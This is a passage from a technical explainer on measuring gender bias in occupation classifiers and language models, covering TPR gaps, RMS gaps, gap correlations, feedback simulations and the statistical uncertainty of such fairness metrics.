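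If the tester pools people across all occupations, the overall TPR equals accuracy. Each person has one correct occupation, so the share of positives that the classifier finds is the share of people it labels correctly. The results of He and colleagues are consistent with this. For BERT, a language model from 2018, accuracy was 84.69% for men and 83.50% for women, a difference of 1.19 points, and the reported overall gap was 1.189. They subtract women's rate from men's, so the gap would be −1.19 points as female minus male.

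He and colleagues report BERT's RMS gap as a fraction, 0.144, and its overall gap in percentage points, 1.189. In the same units, the RMS gap is 14.4 points, about 12 times the overall gap. BERT was almost equally accurate for women and men overall, but its accuracy often differed quite a lot between women and men in the same occupation.

The overall gap also depends on which occupations women and men have. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of female nurses and 95% of male nurses, but only 55% of female surgeons and 60% of male surgeons. Both gaps are −5 points. If the test set has 100 female nurses, 20 female surgeons, 20 male nurses and 100 male surgeons, the classifier is right about 84% of the women and 66% of the men. The overall gap is +18 points, even though women have a lower TPR in both occupations. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because nurses are easier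 to recognize than surgeons and most of the women are nurses, while most of the men are surgeons.

The two summaries can therefore disagree about which method of reducing bias works best. In a comparison by He et al., FairFil had a smaller overall gap than Context-Debias, 0.746 points against 0.931, but a larger RMS gap, 14.2 points against 13.7. Their own method, MABEL, did better than both on each summary. It halved BERT's overall gap, from 1.189 to 0.599 points, but reduced the RMS gap by only 8%, to 13.2 points, so reporting only the overall gap would make the improvement look much larger.

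### How the summary changes the verdict on Llama

The same disagreement appears in newer work. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, published in February 2026, compares several methods of reducing bias in two language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which predict occupations on a small version of Bias in Bios. One method, DDP, rewrites the prompt using a causal model of how the training data might link a person's gender to the language model's decisions. The paper's own method, BBA, finds neurons that contribute to differences between groups and holds their activity at a constant value.

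All results in the table are in percentage points. The accuracy gap is women's accuracy minus men's, calculated from the paper's figures. The other two gaps are as reported in the paper.

| | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Accuracy gap | Overall TPR gap | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, unmodified | 76.39 | 69.16 | +7.23 | 6.05 | 28.50 |
| Llama-3.1 with DDP | 80.47 | 74.30 | +6.17 | 5.72 | 30.41 |
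| Llama-3.2, unmodified | 74.84 | 68.68 | +6.16 | 4.50 | 25.61 |
| Llama-3.2 with DDP | 56.14 | 53.92 | +2.22 | 1.20 | 29.08 |
| Llama-3.2 with BBA | 79.41 | 70.01 | +9.40 | 1.02 | 10.48 |

On Llama-3.1, DDP reduced the overall gap from 6.05 to 5.72 points but raised the RMS gap from 28.50 to 30.41. Whether DDP appears to make the model fairer therefore depends on which gap is used. Both changes are small and reported without margins of error, so neither is strong evidence about DDP.

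The disagreement is larger on Llama-3.2, where DDP cut the overall gap by almost three quarters but raised the RMS gap by 3.5 points. Accuracy fell by about 19 points for women and 15 for men, and the accuracy gap shrank because women lost more. The RMS gap is the better guide for a recruiter who searches for one occupation at a time, and its rise suggests that DDP made the typical search less fair as well as less accurate.

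The paper tests five existing methods on both Llama models, and the overall gap and the RMS gap moved in opposite directions in four of these ten comparisons, so DDP is not an isolated case. In one of the four, both changes were smaller than 0.1 points.

The paper also leaves unclear what its overall gap measures. It takes its definition from He and colleagues and describes it in almost the same words. In He and colleagues' results, the overall gaps nearly match the accuracy gaps, but in this paper they do not. For the unmodified Llama-3.1, the accuracy gap is 7.23 points and the reported overall gap is 6.05. The researchers may have averaged each gender's TPRs over occupations, giving every occupation equal weight, and then compared the two averages.

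For DDP, the accuracy gap and the reported overall gap both shrink, so the verdict is the same by either measure. For BBA on Llama-3.2, the reported overall gap fell from 4.50 to 1.02 points, but the accuracy gap grew from 6.16 to 9.40. The overall accuracy reported after BBA is slightly inconsistent with the figures for women and men, so one of the three may be a misprint, but correcting any one of them would still leave an accuracy gap of at least 8 points. The RMS gap fell by more than half. BBA thus seems to have made Llama-3.2 treat women and men in the same occupation more alike, while increasing the difference between the share of all women and the share of all men whom it labels correctly.

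## Relating the gaps to the share of women in each class

The RMS gap measures how large a classifier's gaps are, but not which occupations they are in. The gaps are more worrying if the classifier more often misses whichever gender is less common in an occupation. The gap correlation measures how closely the gaps follow this pattern. It is the Pearson correlation, across occupations, between the gap and the share of women in the occupation.

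To calculate it, a tester subtracts the average share from each class's share of women, and the average gap from each class's gap. If *S* and *G* are the results for one class, the correlation is

*r* = Σ *SG* / √(Σ *S*² × Σ *G*²)

In the three-occupation example from the previous section, the TPR gap was +0.20 for nurses, −0.20 for surgeons and 0 for teachers. Suppose women are 90% of the nurses, 15% of the surgeons and 60% of the teachers. The average share of women across the three occupations is 55%, and the average gap is 0.

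| | Share of women | *S* | *G* | *SG* | *S*² | *G*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 90% | 35 | 0.20 | 7 | 1,225 | 0.04 |
| Surgeons | 15% | −40 | −0.20 | 8 | 1,600 | 0.04 |
| Teachers | 60% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0 | 0 | 15 | 2,850 | 0.08 |

The correlation is 15 / √(2,850 × 0.08), or 0.99, so the three gaps lie almost exactly on a rising straight line.

A Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1. The appendix by Orgad and Belinkov gives the range as 0 to 1, which must be a mistake, because their own precision correlations on balanced test sets are −0.80 and −0.89. A negative value means that the measure tends to be lower for women, relative to men, in occupations with more women. A value near zero means only that the gaps, which may still be large, do not rise or fall steadily with the share of women.

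### Why the correlation needs a measure of size beside it

Suppose developers shrink all three gaps tenfold, to +0.02, −0.02 and 0. The top of the fraction falls from 15 to 1.5 and the bottom falls by the same factor, so *r* is still 0.99. Orgad and colleagues point out that the correlation ignores the size of the gaps, as their results on WinoBias show. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training sentences cut the sum of absolute TPR gaps from 4.88 to 2.04, but the gap correlation only fell from 0.65 to 0.61, a change that could easily be due to chance. Someone who looked only at the correlation would have concluded that the method had failed.

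The correlation also stays the same if every gap shifts by the same amount. Subtracting 0.30 from each gap in the example gives −0.10 for nurses, −0.50 for surgeons and −0.30 for teachers. Women then have the lower TPR in all three occupations, but *r* is still 0.99.

A line fitted through the points gives the missing information. Its slope is Σ *SG* / Σ *S*², which is 15 / 2,850 in the original example, so an occupation with 10 percentage points more women tends to have a gap about 0.05 higher. Shrinking the gaps tenfold makes the slope ten times smaller. Subtracting 0.30 from every gap doesn't change the slope but moves the point where the line crosses zero. In the original example the line crosses zero at a share of 55%, so women tend to have the lower TPR in occupations below that share. After the subtraction, the line stays below zero even for an occupation with only women.

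### The correlations for Bias in Bios

De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the gap correlation for three kinds of classifier that were common in 2019. The simplest, bag-of-words, represents a biography by the words it contains, without their order. The second averages word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The third is a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in sequence. The researchers trained and tested each kind twice, once on the original biographies and once on scrubbed ones.

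| Classifier | With explicit gender words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

All six correlations are strong. Scrubbing lowered each of them and also made the gaps smaller, but most of the pattern survived.

Language models from 2024 still show a related pattern. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) asked four of these models to predict occupations from biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. For each occupation, they took 270 biographies without names or pronouns, half about women, and inserted each of 470 first names in turn. They correlated each name's TPR with the percentage of people with that name who are female. They calculated this correlation across names within one occupation, so its values are not comparable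 with those in the table.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.55 for pastors, who are 24% women in the dataset, and +0.68 for dietitians, who are 93% women. The model tended to classify pastors correctly more often when they had men's names, and dietitians when they had women's names. For one biography of a sports fan who writes Christian devotional books, the model predicted "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Margarete.

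Every name went into the same biographies, so differences in how women and men describe themselves cannot explain these results. But like the gap correlation, the correlation of 0.68 measures how consistent the relationship is, not how many dietitians the model misses because of their names.

### What 28 points can support

A gap correlation on Bias in Bios is calculated from 28 points, one per occupation, however many biographies there are. If we treat the 28 occupations as a random sample of all occupations, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.70 to 0.93 for a correlation of 0.85, and about 0.51 to 0.87 for one of 0.74. Any correlation between −0.37 and 0.37 could easily be due to chance. These ranges are only a rough guide, because the occupations are the most common ones in a set of web pages rather than a random sample.

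The data clearly show that the gaps in 2019 rose with the share of women. The correlation was 0.86 for word embeddings and 0.82 for the recurrent network, but this difference is too small to show that word embeddings produced a stronger pattern, because retraining the same classifier can change the correlation by as much. When Orgad and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier ten times, its correlation averaged 0.76 and typically varied by about 0.07. The drop after scrubbing is a little more convincing, because it appeared for all three classifiers on the same occupations.

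An occupation also affects the correlation more the further its share of women is from the average, even though the formula gives every occupation equal weight. In Orgad and Belinkov's figures for Bias in Bios, six occupations are more than 80% women (dietitians, nurses, paralegals, yoga teachers, models and interior designers), and none is between 63% and 80%. These six account for 57% of the total squared distance from the average share (the Σ *S*² in the formula), so the correlation depends heavily on whether their gaps are positive.

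Professors, by contrast, make up 30% of the biographies, but their share of women (45.1%) is almost exactly the average across occupations. Their gap therefore adds almost nothing to the numerator of the correlation, and an unusually large gap in either direction can only weaken the correlation.

This makes the correlation less reliable, because the occupations that influence it most are the ones where one gender is rare. The test set contains few female rappers and few male dietitians, for example. Errors in the gaps for such occupations usually weaken a correlation, but with so few influential points they can also strengthen it by chance. De-Arteaga and colleagues provide a scatter plot of the 28 gaps, which lets readers see whether a few occupations produce the result.

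### Shares from training data or from labor statistics

The tester also has to choose where the shares of women come from. Shares from the training data are the natural choice for testing whether a classifier has picked up the imbalance in that data. Labor statistics are better for testing whether its errors affect the gender that is rarer in the workforce. The two sources can differ considerably. Women are 49% of the physicians in Bias in Bios but 38% in the US statistics behind WinoBias.

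Orgad and colleagues compared the two sources of shares while studying whether classifiers with higher gap correlations also hold more information about gender in their internal representations. For the TPR gap on Bias in Bios, they found a moderate relationship in models whose final layer they had retrained, but it disappeared when they replaced the shares from the training data with shares from labor statistics. They concluded that gap correlations are less reliable than other measures because they depend so heavily on which shares a tester uses. The evidence also fits a milder conclusion, that the two versions measure different things and researchers should state which one they report.

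Labor statistics are also hard to use because their categories rarely match a classifier's labels. Orgad and colleagues had to drop 6 of the 28 occupations because they had no match. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) describes the same problem with the US category "Writers and Authors", which combines two occupations that a survey of stereotypes had rated separately. That survey is a third possible source. It asked people how strongly they associate each occupation with men, which is closer to what "stereotype" means than either kind of headcount.

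Prompted language models make the choice harder, since they can classify biographies without training on Bias in Bios. The text they learned from is enormous and usually secret. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, avoided this problem by studying OLMo 3, whose training data is public. They asked the model to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying a gender, and compared the results with US labor statistics for 2025.

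In the examples used to train OLMo 3 to follow instructions, most of the 15 occupations were associated mainly with men. Yet the model made its characters women more often than labor statistics would suggest, except in heavily male occupations. Each later stage of training increased this tendency, and by the last stage the odds of a female character were about three times those for the original model, though the differences between occupations persisted. So neither the training examples nor the labor statistics would have been a good predictor of how often this model makes characters in a given occupation women.

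These results concern invented characters, not error rates, but they suggest that a newer model may lean toward women overall while keeping the old ranking of occupations. A correlation would not detect such a uniform lean.

### How a lower TPR makes a minority smaller

De-Arteaga and colleagues are concerned about how the pattern could affect recruiting. They prove that if women are a minority in an occupation and have a lower TPR than men, women's share of the people correctly labeled with that occupation is smaller than their share of the occupation. The same holds for men when they are the minority and have the lower TPR.

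The proof uses the relationship from the discussion of ratios. The number of women per man among the correctly labeled people equals the number of women per man in the occupation times the ratio of women's TPR to men's. If women have the lower TPR, that ratio is below 1, so there are fewer women per man among the correctly labeled people than in the occupation. Women therefore make up a smaller share of the correctly labeled people than of the occupation.

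The proof works for any mix of women and men, so women do not need to be a minority for their share to fall. If women are 90% of nurses and have the lower TPR, they make up less than 90% of the recognized nurses, which brings that group closer to balance. The condition about minorities only determines whether a lower TPR increases an imbalance or reduces it.

The researchers' main example is surgeons, 14.6% of whom are women in their test data. The bag-of-words classifier, with gender words included, recognizes 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 points. Out of every 1,000 surgeons, 146 are women and 854 are men. The classifier recognizes about 80 of the women and 606 of the men, so women are 11.6% of the surgeons it recognizes.

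A positive gap correlation does not by itself mean that a classifier increases imbalances. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that their gaps tend to be negative where women are the minority and positive where men are, and they treat this pattern as equivalent to a positive correlation. Both are true in their data. But in the example where every gap is 0.30 lower, the classifier reduces the imbalance among nurses even though the correlation is 0.99. A tester has to check the sign of each occupation's gap to find out which imbalances a classifier increases.

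### What happens if the selection repeats

De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that drops like the one from 14.6% to 11.6% could compound. The people who get jobs affect an occupation's gender balance, and later classifiers may learn from the new balance. The researchers simulated this for the recurrent network. They fitted a line like the one described above to the network's TPR gaps and used it to predict the gap for any share of women. Starting from a given share, they calculated women's share of the true positives, used that as the share in the next pool of candidates, and repeated the process ten times.

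In the simulation, the share of whichever gender starts as the minority shrinks with each round. The same gap can come from different pairs of TPRs, such as 60% and 80% or 70% and 90%, and these lead to different shares, so the simulation gives a range of shares for each gap. The printed formula for the next share adds the gap instead of subtracting it, which is probably a misprint because it would make the minority grow.

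If the TPRs for surgeons stayed at 54.5% for women and 71% for men, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6% in the first round, 9.2% in the second, about 4% after five rounds and about 1% after ten. The decline is faster in the simulation because the line predicts a more negative gap as the share of women falls.

The simulation is best understood as an illustration of the arithmetic. In it, no one enters the occupation from medical school, and no one the classifier misses gets another chance. Each round also has to involve new people. If the same classifier were run on the same biographies again, it would identify the same surgeons, and the share of women would stay at 11.6%. For the decline to continue, each new group of surgeons must have the same gender mix as the surgeons the classifier identified in the previous group. That could happen if, for example, women avoid a specialty in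 which they see few women, but the simulation assumes it without testing it.

### How far the argument reaches

The theorem covers only true positives, but a recruiter who searches for surgeons sees everyone the classifier labels "surgeon", including the false positives. Women are nearly half of the people in Bias in Bios who are not surgeons. If the classifier mislabeled women and men as surgeons at the same rate, nearly half of the false positives would be women, and women's share of the search results would rise. For only 14.6% of the false positives to be women, the FPR for women would have to be less than a fifth of the FPR for men.

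A classifier that misses female surgeons more often than male ones could still show a recruiter a list with a larger share of women than the profession has, if enough of the people it wrongly labels as surgeons are women. This does not help the female surgeons, assuming the recruiter eventually notices who is not a surgeon. A company therefore cannot check for the problem by counting the women in its search results.

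The argument also assumes that hiring follows the classifier's output. Women will be 11.6% of the surgeons hired only if employers choose among the surgeons the classifier recognizes without regard to gender and do not find candidates in other ways. A recruiter who tries to interview women could offset the classifier's errors, and one who prefers men would add to them. Some professional networks list people's occupations in a separate field, so recruiters there do not need to predict them from biographies.

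De-Arteaga and colleagues draw on the idea of compounding injustice from political philosophy, which holds that people have a duty not to harm others in ways that build on earlier injustices against them. They apply it only where the existing imbalance results from past discrimination. If few men become dietitians for other reasons, a classifier that overlooks male dietitians increases the imbalance but does not compound an injustice.

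Even if this condition isn't met, equal opportunity gives a separate reason to object. A female surgeon who goes unnoticed loses a chance that a similar man would have had, whatever the reason for the shortage of female surgeons. This would still be true if half of all surgeons were women.

### When a language model trains on its own biographies

Text written by language models is now common on the web, so newer models partly learn from the output of older ones. This could create another feedback loop, in which associations between gender and occupation grow stronger with each new model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026) tests this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from 2024. The researchers first trained it on 27,752 real biographies from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers for each occupation. They then had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this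 for five rounds.

They produced the new texts in two ways. The model either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography or wrote a biography from scratch after seeing three real examples. After each round, they gave the model real test biographies and asked it to choose between the correct occupation and one fixed alternative, such as paralegal for an attorney. The table shows the results when the same model kept training from round to round.

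| Round | Continuing real openings: RMS gap | Accuracy | Writing from examples: RMS gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real texts only) | 13.18 | 80.05% | 13.18 | 80.05% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 80.79% | 16.36 | 78.76% |
| 2 | 15.37 | 79.72% | 18.82 | 78.87% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 80.47% | 15.64 | 77.84% |
| 4 | 20.37 | 81.93% | 13.93 | 76.53% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 77.38% | 13.45 | 71.66% |

The gaps are in percentage points. The main text defines the score as the average of the squared gaps, but the appendix and tables define it as their root mean square, which matches the numbers. For round 0, the root mean square of the 28 published gaps is 13.18, while the average of their squares is about 174. On the scale that Romanov and colleagues used, the scores are 0.13 and 0.20. They are still not comparable with the 0.173 in that earlier paper, because the earlier classifier chose among 28 occupations and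 this one chooses between two.

When the model continued real openings, its RMS gap rose by about half in four rounds. Synthetic text seems to be the cause, since the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points when the researchers kept training on real biographies. When they began each round from the starting model and trained it only on the latest synthetic texts, the gap also rose, to 17.9 and 18.9 points by round five.

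When the model wrote from examples and kept training, the gap rose to 18.82 and then fell almost back to where it started. The gap probably fell because the model got worse at the task: its accuracy dropped to 71.66%, and guessing would give 50%. A model that guesses, or always prefers the same one of two occupations, treats women and men alike because it is no longer using the biography.

The paper argues that bias grows before a model's general abilities visibly decline, but the early rounds fit this claim better than the later ones. After one round of continuing real openings, the RMS gap had risen by 2.7 points, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had hardly changed. By round four, when the gap peaked, the MMLU score had fallen from 42% to 34%, where guessing would give 25%. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary over repeated runs, so some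 of the ups and downs may be chance.

A larger RMS gap does not show that the old associations became stronger, because gaps can grow in either direction. The paper supports the claim that they became stronger with results for individual occupations. Gaps here are women's TPR minus men's, so their signs are the reverse of the paper's. Between round 0 and round 4 of continuing real openings, the gap went from +8.75 to +25.43 points for nurses and from −20.50 to −45.11 for attorneys. Other occupations did not fit this pattern. The gap for rappers, for instance, went from −15.26 to +5.40, although fewer than 10% of the rappers are women.

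The gap correlation can summarize all 28 occupations. Combining the paper's gaps with Orgad and Belinkov's shares of women gives a correlation of 0.40 for round 0 and 0.44 for round 4, which is practically no change. But the slope became steeper. An occupation with 10 percentage points more women tended to have a gap 2.0 points higher in round 0 and 3.5 points higher in round 4.

These correlations are much lower than those from 2019, possibly because the classifier had to choose between two occupations. Dietitians are 93% women, and the alternative offered for them is nurse, which is 91% women. Gender therefore does little to tell them apart, and the gap for dietitians was only −0.85 points at the start. It makes more sense to compare each gap with the difference in the share of women between the two occupations. For attorneys, this difference is 38% minus 85%, or −47 points.

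Measured this way, the correlation is 0.69 for round 0 and 0.85 for round 4. Many of the pairs appear twice, once in each direction, so there are fewer than 28 independent points. Still, the increase is better evidence than the RMS gap that the model's errors came to follow the gender imbalances in the data more closely.

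## How many examples a trustworthy gap needs

A test set is only a sample, so the gap measured on it is partly due to chance. Chance has the largest effect when a group is small. For example, rappers are the smallest class in Bias in Bios, and only about 34 of the roughly 352 rappers in the test set are women.

Suppose a classifier's TPR for female rappers is 70%. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured TPR and the true one:

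standard error of a TPR = √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of people of one gender in the class. For 34 women and a measured TPR of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 34), or 0.079. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The true TPR could be 55% or 85%.

### The margin of error for a gap

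The female and male rappers are different people, so the chance errors in their TPRs are independent, and the squares of the standard errors add up:

standard error of the gap = √(women's standard error² + men's standard error²)

With about 318 men and the same TPR, the standard error is 0.026 for the men's TPR and 0.083 for the gap. The 95% confidence interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 × 0.083, or 16 points. If the measured gap is −10 points, the interval runs from −26 to +6, so the tester cannot tell which gender the classifier favors. Even an unlimited number of male rappers would only reduce the margin to 15 points.

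*Balancing the Scales* (2024) lists the number of women and men in each occupation, so we can estimate the margins for other classes. In the table, we assume a test set with a quarter of the biographies and a TPR of 70% for everyone.

| Occupation | Women in test set | Men in test set | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 13,323 | 16,205 | ±1.1 points |
| Surgeon | 493 | 2,825 | ±4.4 points |
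| Nurse | 4,309 | 434 | ±4.5 points |
| Dietitian | 922 | 72 | ±11.0 points |
| DJ | 53 | 319 | ±13.4 points |
| Rapper | 34 | 318 | ±16.2 points |

De-Arteaga and colleagues found a gap of −16.5 points for surgeons. The confidence interval is about −21 to −12, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For a gap of the same size among rappers, the interval would only just exclude zero.

The formula is unreliable when a TPR is close to 0% or 100%. If the classifier recognizes all 34 female rappers, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the TPR is known exactly. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For 34 out of 34, it runs from 90% to 100%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) uses this interval for rates in its toolbox for comparing groups.

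*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian interval for small groups. For a TPR gap, the method draws thousands of plausible TPRs for each gender, given the numbers of correct and missed cases, subtracts them in pairs and keeps the middle 95% of the differences. One example in the paper compares how often a classifier makes a positive prediction for different groups, one of which had only two people. The standard formula gave an interval of −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow, while the Bayesian one ran from −0.190 to 0.488. Two people are too few for any formula to reveal much, and the Bayesian interval depends so heavily on what the method assumes before seeing any data that it doesn't even contain the measured gap.

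### Why chance inflates absolute gaps

Chance errors in a signed gap average out to zero, but they don't cancel if the signs are dropped. If the true gap for rappers were zero, the measured gap would be positive in some test sets and negative in others, but its average size would still be √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error, which is 6.6 points.

A sum of absolute gaps adds up such errors from every class. If the TPR were 70% for both genders in all 28 occupations, the expected sum on this test set would be 0.73, although the true sum would be zero. Six occupations (rappers, DJs, yoga teachers, interior designers, paralegals and dietitians) would contribute 43% of it. Orgad and Belinkov's sum of 2.35 is far larger, so chance cannot explain most of it. But subtracting 0.73 from 2.35 would overcorrect, because the inflation shrinks as the true gap grows. With a standard error of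 8.3 points, the measured gap would average 10.9 points if the true gap were 10, and almost exactly 20 if the true gap were 20.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that this inflation affects several common summaries. They considered the average distance of many groups from their mean on one performance measure, such as accuracy by age or language. Their proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. Applying this to each group shows that the expected measured distance exceeds the true one. The same argument applies to an absolute gap between women and men.

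The variance across groups is inflated by exactly the average squared standard error of the groups, so subtracting that average removes the inflation.

### Correcting the RMS gap

A similar correction works for squared gaps between two genders. Write the measured gap as the true gap *g* plus a chance error *e* that averages zero. Then

average of (*g* + *e*)² = *g*² + 2*g* × (average of *e*) + average of *e*² = *g*² + standard error²

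The middle term vanishes, so subtracting the squared standard error from the squared measured gap gives the right answer on average. This is Lum and colleagues' correction for two groups, multiplied by two. Over *C* classes, the corrected RMS gap is

√(Σ (measured gap² − standard error²) / *C*)

If the sum is negative, the tester reports zero. Negative values for individual classes should stay in the sum, because setting them to zero would bring back part of the inflation.

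On the full test set, correcting for chance would lower Romanov and colleagues' RMS gap only slightly, from 0.173 to about 0.169, assuming every TPR is about 70%. With a tenth as many test biographies, chance alone would produce an RMS gap of 0.121, and the correction would lower a measured gap of 0.173 to 0.123.

A tester also needs an interval for the summary, but bootstrapping, the obvious method, can give a badly wrong one. Bootstrapping draws many new samples from the test set, with replacement, recomputes the result for each, and uses the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty. Each new sample contains the chance errors of the original test set plus new ones from the resampling, so the inflation roughly doubles and subtracting it once does not remove all of it.

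Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both parts, which they call double correction. For a TPR gap, this means computing the following for each gender in each bootstrap sample and subtracting both results from the squared gap:

TPR × (1 − TPR) × (2/*n* − 1/*n*²)

A test of the method used simulated data with 100 groups of 50 people. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of simulations.

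| Intervals that contained the true variance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups have the same true accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| True accuracy ranges from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

They also compared a real income classifier's TPRs across five racial groups and across eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated a disparity in both cases, but the double-corrected ones included zero. The data therefore could not establish a difference, which does not show that the classifier treated the groups equally.

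### Is WinoBias too small?

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, argues that common test sets for gender bias are too small to detect anything but very large gaps. The method treats each example as a rough estimate of the gap and averages them. Bernstein's inequality, a mathematical limit on how far an average is likely to stray from the truth, then gives a confidence interval. When half the examples belong to each group, confirming a gap with 95% confidence requires

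*n* > (2 × variance + 4/3 × gap) × 3.689 / gap²

Ethayarajh calculates that confirming a system is 5 percentage points more accurate on stereotypical sentences takes 11,903 examples, with the variance set to its maximum of 4. That is about 3.8 times the 3,160 examples in WinoBias. By this method, WinoBias is large enough to confirm only gaps of at least 9.75 points.

This result depends heavily on the assumed variance. An example the system gets wrong counts as +2 or −2, depending on its group, and one it gets right counts as 0. The variance can reach 4 only if the system gets every sentence wrong. With an error rate of 20%, the variance is about 0.8, and the formula requires only about 2,450 examples. With the usual standard error, the number required falls to about 1,000, and the margin for the whole of WinoBias is 2.8 points.

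Ethayarajh's experiment also suggests that the intervals are wider than necessary. In a test of how often annotators disagreed about different kinds of text, the 95% intervals contained the true difference every time, even with only 100 examples. The figure of 3.8 is therefore better read as a worst-case guarantee than as the amount of data a tester needs. But all these calculations treat the sentences as independent, and WinoBias reuses 40 occupations, so its real margin may be larger than 2.8 points.

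### Permutation tests and many classes

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one. The tester shuffles the gender labels many times and recomputes the gap after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least that large, in either direction.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, show that shuffling group labels across everyone can cause false alarms. They simulated two groups of 200 people and a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% for both. One group had about 160 positive examples and the other about 40. Shuffling gave each group about 100 positive examples, so the shuffled gaps varied less than real ones. As a result, the test gave false alarms 12.2% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

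The proposed solution is to divide each gap by its standard error before comparing, which reduced the rate to 4.9%. A basic bootstrap had a rate of 10.8%, little better than shuffling without this step. For a TPR gap, a tester can also shuffle gender only among people who belong to the class, such as actual surgeons, which keeps the numbers of women and men in that group the same. Copying the printed algorithm literally would be a mistake, because its last step counts the shuffles that give a smaller value than the real data.

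Testing 28 occupations also makes false alarms more likely. If a classifier has no true gaps and each of 28 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 76%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Sutariya and Petersen include in their toolbox, keeps that chance at 5% or less. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The correction makes small classes even harder to judge. The gap for rappers would have to be about 26 points to pass the first comparison.

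For professors, a gap of just over one point can be statistically significant, which says nothing about whether it matters.

### Variation between training runs

The intervals so far describe one trained classifier and do not show what would happen if developers retrained it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates ways of making a commercial early warning system fairer, states this limit for its own intervals, which it computes from 5,000 bootstrap samples while holding each method's learned settings fixed.

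Retraining a classifier can change its gap considerably even when accuracy barely changes. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) trained language models to detect toxic comments, changing only the random seed between runs, the number that determines the random choices in training. For one model, DeBERTa-L, a measure of departure from equalized odds ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

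The order of the training examples may be the main reason fairness varies between training runs. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks 50 times under each of several conditions. Changing the order made fairness vary almost as much as changing every random factor, while changing only the starting weights had little effect. Predictions for under-represented groups varied the most. They suggest measuring the variation between successive passes through the data in a single run, which takes much less computation than retraining. Their evidence comes from census data and photographs, so anyone classifying text should first check this method against a few full runs.

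Jourdan and colleagues measured how the gap on Bias in Bios varies when the data are resampled and the classifier is retrained. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and trained a classifier on each sample. In the smaller samples, the TPR gap for surgeons was usually negative but sometimes positive. Small test sets may explain much of this variation. A sample of 10,000 leaves about 15 female surgeons for testing. If the true gap were −16.5 points, as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, roughly one such test set in nine would give a positive gap by chance.

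For small samples, Jourdan and colleagues recommend measuring demographic parity, the gap between the shares of women and men given a label, because it varied less than the gap in error rates. But the classifier labels only a few percent of women and men as surgeons, so the gap between those shares has less room to vary. It also doesn't show whether the classifier makes more errors for one gender than the other.

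A developer comparing training methods should report the average and standard deviation of the gap over several training runs. More runs reduce the uncertainty from training but not from the test set, since testing ten classifiers on the same 34 female rappers still provides evidence about only 34 women.

### Variation between prompts

When the classifier is a language model, its answers also depend on the prompt. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that formatting changes alone could move accuracy by up to 76 points. Newer models are still sensitive to formatting on bias tests. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran two such tests on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using each of 22 prompt formats five times. The formats differed only in how they listed the possible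 answers and whether the model had to answer before or after its explanation.

For a typical model and topic, the format accounted for between 55% and 90% of the variance in the bias score, depending on which score was used. These percentages are somewhat inflated, because with 22 formats and five runs each, chance alone would produce about 19%. They also don't measure the size of the changes. On questions about gender identity whose context made the answer clear, GLM 4.7 Flash scored between 0.09 and 0.22 across formats, on a scale from −1 to 1. On some other topics the score changed sign, and in several categories the ranking of the models changed almost completely.

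*BiAxisBias* (2026) found a milder effect when it reworded questions without changing their meaning. Three different wordings changed 10.5% of the outcomes on average, but asking three times with identical wording changed 6.3%. Each model's bias score still varied by 5 to 14 points across five wordings, although the ranking stayed mostly the same. Results were even steadier in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), where Gemma 3 12B made hiring decisions on applications that another model had altered to signal different traits. When the researchers generated new alterations, the differences in acceptance rates typically moved by only 0.64 points, and none changed sign.

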